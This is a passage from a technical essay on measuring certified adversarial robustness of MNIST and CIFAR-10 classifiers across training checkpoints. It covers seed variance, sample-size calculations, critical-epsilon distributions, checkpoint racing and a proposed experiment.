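| Certified, as a share of correct points | 50% | 48% |

The late checkpoint scores higher if the experimenter divides by all points, but lower if they divide by only the correctly classified ones. Both conventions are common. Mao and colleagues divide by all test images, while Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, exclude images that the network misclassifies.

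Dividing by all images mixes accuracy with robustness, so a network can improve its score just by classifying more images correctly. Dividing by only the correctly classified images raises a network's score when it gets difficult images wrong, since they drop out of the calculation. The constant classifier scores 10% by the first method and 100% by the second.

Another option is to count only the points that both checkpoints classify correctly. Suppose the late checkpoint correctly classifies all 900 points that the early one does, plus 80 new ones. If 10 of its certified points are among the new 80, it certifies 460 of the shared 900, or 51%, which is a larger share than the early checkpoint certifies. If 40 are among the new ones, it certifies 430 of the shared points, or 48%, which is a smaller share. The totals in the table are consistent with both cases, so the experimenter has to keep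 the result for every point.

Because some points are undecided, the number of truly robust points is between 450 and 630 at the early checkpoint and between 470 and 580 at the late one, so either checkpoint could be the more robust by any of these measures. If a paper publishes all the counts, readers can calculate whichever percentage they need and see how much the undecided points could change it.

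### How many training runs

Le and Cao stopped training ten MNIST networks at 99.4% accuracy. The networks' certified robustness at ε = 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and the gap between the most and least certifiable networks reached 83 points.

The number of runs needed to see through this variation follows from a standard formula, which Huang also uses. Let s be the standard deviation across seeds, n the number of independently trained networks at each stage, and Δ the true difference between the stages. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2s²/n). A test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. To pass that test 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Therefore

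Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2s²/n)

and, solving for n,

n = 2 × 2.80² × s² / Δ²

With s = 28.9 and Δ = 10 points, n is about 131 networks per stage, or 262 in total. The smallest difference the test would reliably detect is 36 points with 10 networks per stage and 21 points with 30. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, suggests 10 seeds as a practical minimum and calls 30 comfortable, but neither would be enough to reliably detect a 10-point difference here.

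Testing more images on one network doesn't replace training more networks from different seeds. Krishnamachari gives the example of a million data packets from one simulation run, which amount to one experimental unit observed a million times. Similarly, an experimenter can learn a great deal about one network from 10,000 test images, but very little about how other seeds would turn out. A general claim about training length therefore requires many runs. A single run is enough if the question is only whether one particular network was more robust at epoch 5 than at epoch 200, and in that case the images are the right thing to count.

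Taking both checkpoints from the same run can greatly reduce the number of pairs needed. Some seeds may produce networks that are easy to certify throughout training, and subtracting the early result from the late one removes this shared effect. If the two results have correlation ρ across seeds, the variance of their difference is 2s²(1 − ρ), so the required number of pairs is 131 × (1 − ρ).

| Correlation between checkpoints | Pairs needed |
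|---|---|
| 0 | 131 |
| 0.3 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 66 |
| 0.7 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 14 |

With so few pairs, the experimenter also has to allow for uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation, which raises the last figure to about 16.

The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured it for certified fractions. As a rough comparison, in four examples from Huang's study of 450 training runs, a statistic from the first third of training explained between 14% and 30% of the variation in final accuracy, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.37 to 0.55. Certified fractions at two checkpoints might be more closely correlated, since they measure the same property. But if the correlation were 0.5, the experiment would need 66 runs.

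The standard deviation is uncertain too, because it comes from only ten networks. The true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 20 and 50 points, so each stage would need between about 60 and 390 independent networks. The standard deviation also depends on the dataset. On photographs of frost on Mars, Le and Cao found values between 4.9 and 11.8 points, and even the largest would require only 22 networks per stage. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) warn in *How Many Random Seeds?* that such calculations can mislead when the data break a test's assumptions. Certified fractions may well break them, since they can't go below 0% or above 100% and can cluster near either limit.

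Le and Cao also surveyed eleven papers on certified robustness. The largest reported improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. The improvements may still be real, because networks from certified training may vary much less than Le and Cao's ordinary ones. Reporting only the best result from several seeds is more clearly harmful, and according to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers on certified training did this with three seeds. The best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so with a standard deviation of 28.9 points it would overstate a typical result by about 24 points.

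Training logs can't replace extra runs. Huang used early validation loss to account for some of the variation between runs. This narrowed the confidence intervals in eight of nine model comparisons when each model had 50 runs, but by at most 8.8%, and it widened every interval when each model had 10.

### Measuring distances instead of choosing one ε

The spread in Le and Cao's results looks less extreme when expressed as a distance. Near ε = 0.007, the average certified fraction fell by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to ε. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001 in the perturbation a typical image can withstand, which is about 14% of 0.007. The 10-point difference in the sample-size calculation corresponds to only about 5%. A change that small takes many runs to detect, but it may not matter in practice. If training longer halved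 or doubled the distance, a handful of runs would be enough to detect it.

Comparing networks at a single ε can also give the wrong ranking. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) attacked five CIFAR-10 classifiers at several limits. The table shows two of them, with misclassified images counted as errors.

| ε | Error under attack, adversarial training | Error under attack, certified training |
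|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% |

Adversarial training looks better at the smallest limit and much worse at the other two. Of the 22 papers on adversarial robustness that Risse and colleagues checked, 12 reported results for only one limit.

Bosman and colleagues avoid choosing a single ε by estimating a critical ε for each image. This is the largest perturbation limit at which the network provably keeps the correct label. These values form a distribution across images, and the robust fraction at 0.01, for example, is the share of images with a critical ε of at least 0.01. In their study of 12 ordinary MNIST networks, one network was robust on 100% of correctly classified training images at ε = 0.012 and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04 the order was reversed, with the first network robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

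To find each critical ε, they search a grid of 200 values between 0.001 and 0.399. An ordinary binary search starts with the middle value. If the verifier proves the image robust there, the search moves to larger values, and if it finds an adversarial example, the search moves to smaller ones. Each answer halves the range, so eight queries are enough if the verifier answers all of them.

Some queries time out, however, so Bosman and colleagues run several at once, each with a different ε. An adversarial example at one ε also settles every query at a larger ε, and a proof of robustness settles every query at a smaller one. Running two queries at a time cut the average wait per image from 2.7 to 1.9 hours but increased total processor time by a quarter. If timeouts leave a gap, they record the largest ε with a proof as a lower bound and the smallest ε with a known adversarial example as an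 upper bound, which gives an interval for the undecided point.

An experimenter can compare training stages by drawing one curve per checkpoint, showing the fraction of images that are robust at each ε. If the experimenter gives misclassified images a critical ε of zero, the curve also shows ordinary accuracy, which is the share of images with a critical ε above zero. If the late checkpoint's curve is higher everywhere, that checkpoint is more robust at every ε, but if the curves cross, which checkpoint is more robust depends on ε. These curves could show whether attack results on long-trained networks conflict partly because the attacks used different ε limits.

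The median critical ε is a reasonable choice when a single number is more convenient. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues prefer a low quantile, such as the largest ε at which 95% of correctly classified images are still robust. They needed about 200 images to tell reliably which of two networks was better by this measure, or about 100 if they assumed that critical ε values follow a log-normal distribution. That assumption fitted 11 of the 12 ordinary networks, but Bosman and colleagues found that it failed for most adversarially trained ones. A comparison between training objectives should therefore use the 200-image method.

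Cost is the main obstacle. Even with a faster verifier, some CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks were too expensive for precise distributions.

### Racing to find the best checkpoint

Someone who wants to deploy the most robust of twenty checkpoints doesn't need to measure all of them precisely. Racing methods verify every candidate on one image at a time and drop those that fall behind, so most of the computing time goes to the most robust ones.

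König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested a simple version that keeps only the candidates tied for the lead after each image. It starts with the images most likely to expose a weakness, those where the network's two largest outputs are closest together. A misclassified image counts as a failure. This cut verification time from 1,381 hours to 12.8 for 31 MNIST networks and from 558 hours to 13.2 for 27 CIFAR-10 networks. In both cases it found the network with the highest certified fraction.

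On CIFAR-10, the same race always chose a worse network when the images were in random order. König also tested F-Race, a more cautious method that drops a candidate only when a statistical test shows that it is behind. F-Race used more computing time than the sorted race.

Racing is a poor way to study training length because it leaves most candidates with results on only a few images. It identifies a winner but does not show how much better it is than the others, or how robustness changed during training. The winner's score on the images used to select it is also likely to be too high, so the published certified fraction should be measured on new images.

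### A robust fraction cannot rise with ε

For a fixed network and a fixed set of points, the robust fraction cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger ε-ball around a point contains every smaller one.

The MNIST results that Deshmukh and colleagues published for their verification system break this rule:

| Training | ε = 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 18% | 47% | 77% | 78% | 75% |
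| PGD | 30% | 43% | 63% | 65% | 60% |

They drew 512 random test images for each ε, so the points may differ from column to column. But random sampling would give the difference between 18% and 78% a standard error of only about 2.5 points, and the rise is 60 points. If the verifier really proved 78% of images robust at 0.08, about 78% or more must be robust at 0.01. Either some of the percentages are wrong or the columns describe different networks. The paper's conclusion that IBP training gives better certified results than PGD training on MNIST depends on these rows, so it needs a new measurement. (The CIFAR-10 results in the same paper fall with ε, as they should.)

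Anyone comparing checkpoints can run this check for free by using the same points at every ε.

Another check that takes little compute is to multiply the last layer's weights and biases by ten and repeat the attack, which should succeed just as often. If it doesn't, the size of the logits is distorting the comparison, for example by saturating the gradients.

### An experiment that would test the four views

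A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 would be a good subject, because such networks have already shown delayed robustness under attack, which disappeared with batch normalisation. The experiment needs four settings: ordinary training with and without batch normalisation, and adversarial training on the original images alone and with a large set of generated images added. The learning rate should stay constant, since a sudden drop can change robustness by itself.

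1. Train 16 networks in each setting, using the same 16 seeds across settings. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends randomising as many sources of variation as possible, so following that advice, each seed should set the data order and any random image changes as well as the starting weights.
2. Save each network after 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000, 100,000 and 300,000 weight updates. These roughly equal ratios cover both the rapid early changes and the slow late ones. Counting updates instead of epochs keeps the settings comparable when one has more training images.
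3. Give each seed its own random sample of 100 test images, and use it for all of that seed's checkpoints. The differences between checkpoints then come from the same images, while the variation across seeds also reflects the choice of images.
4. Attack every correctly classified image with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, such as DLR, and with a method that doesn't use gradients.
5. Run IBP and CROWN on every correctly classified image, and then branch and bound on those still unsettled, with the same time limit at every checkpoint. Report separately how many images each method certifies.

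At one ε, this comes to 51,200 checkpoint-image pairs, fewer than the 60,000 verification tasks that the organisers of the 2026 competition ran on six networks. Finding critical ε values would take several times as many queries, but attacks and CROWN can narrow the range before branch and bound starts. Sixteen seeds are enough only if the correlation is near 0.9 and the spread is similar to Le and Cao's. The experimenter could estimate both roughly from the first few seeds and then set the final number of seeds.

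Krishnamachari advises choosing one main measure before seeing any results. A suitable measure is the change in each network's median critical ε between 10,000 and 300,000 updates, counting misclassified images as zero.

Measuring the smallest margin, the looseness of IBP's bounds and the share of unstable neurons at each training stage would help explain the results. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) finds that verification difficulty is more closely tied to the first two than to the number of neurons. Mao and colleagues estimate the share of unstable neurons in two ways. Running randomly perturbed copies of an image through the network and counting the neurons that switch gives a lower bound, and IBP gives an upper bound. For one of their CIFAR-10 networks, these bounds were 1.53% and 3.42%. If both rise during training, more neurons really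 are switching. If only the IBP figure rises, the bounds may just be getting looser.

The four views predict different results:

| View | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Longer ordinary training makes networks easier to attack | In both ordinary settings, the attacked fraction rises and the median critical ε falls after test accuracy has levelled off |
| Robustness appears late | Without batch normalisation, the attacked fraction falls late in training and branch and bound certifies more images |
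| The objective and the data decide the direction | Adversarially trained networks lose robustness late in training on the original images but not with the generated ones |
| Bound propagation alone can certify lightly trained networks | CROWN certifies the most images at an early checkpoint, and branch and bound adds few there |

Several of these could be true at once. The results would be hardest to interpret if the attacked fraction fell late in training but the certified fraction did not rise. The undecided fraction would then have grown, and only longer runs of the verifier on those images could show whether the networks had become more robust or just harder to attack with the methods used.
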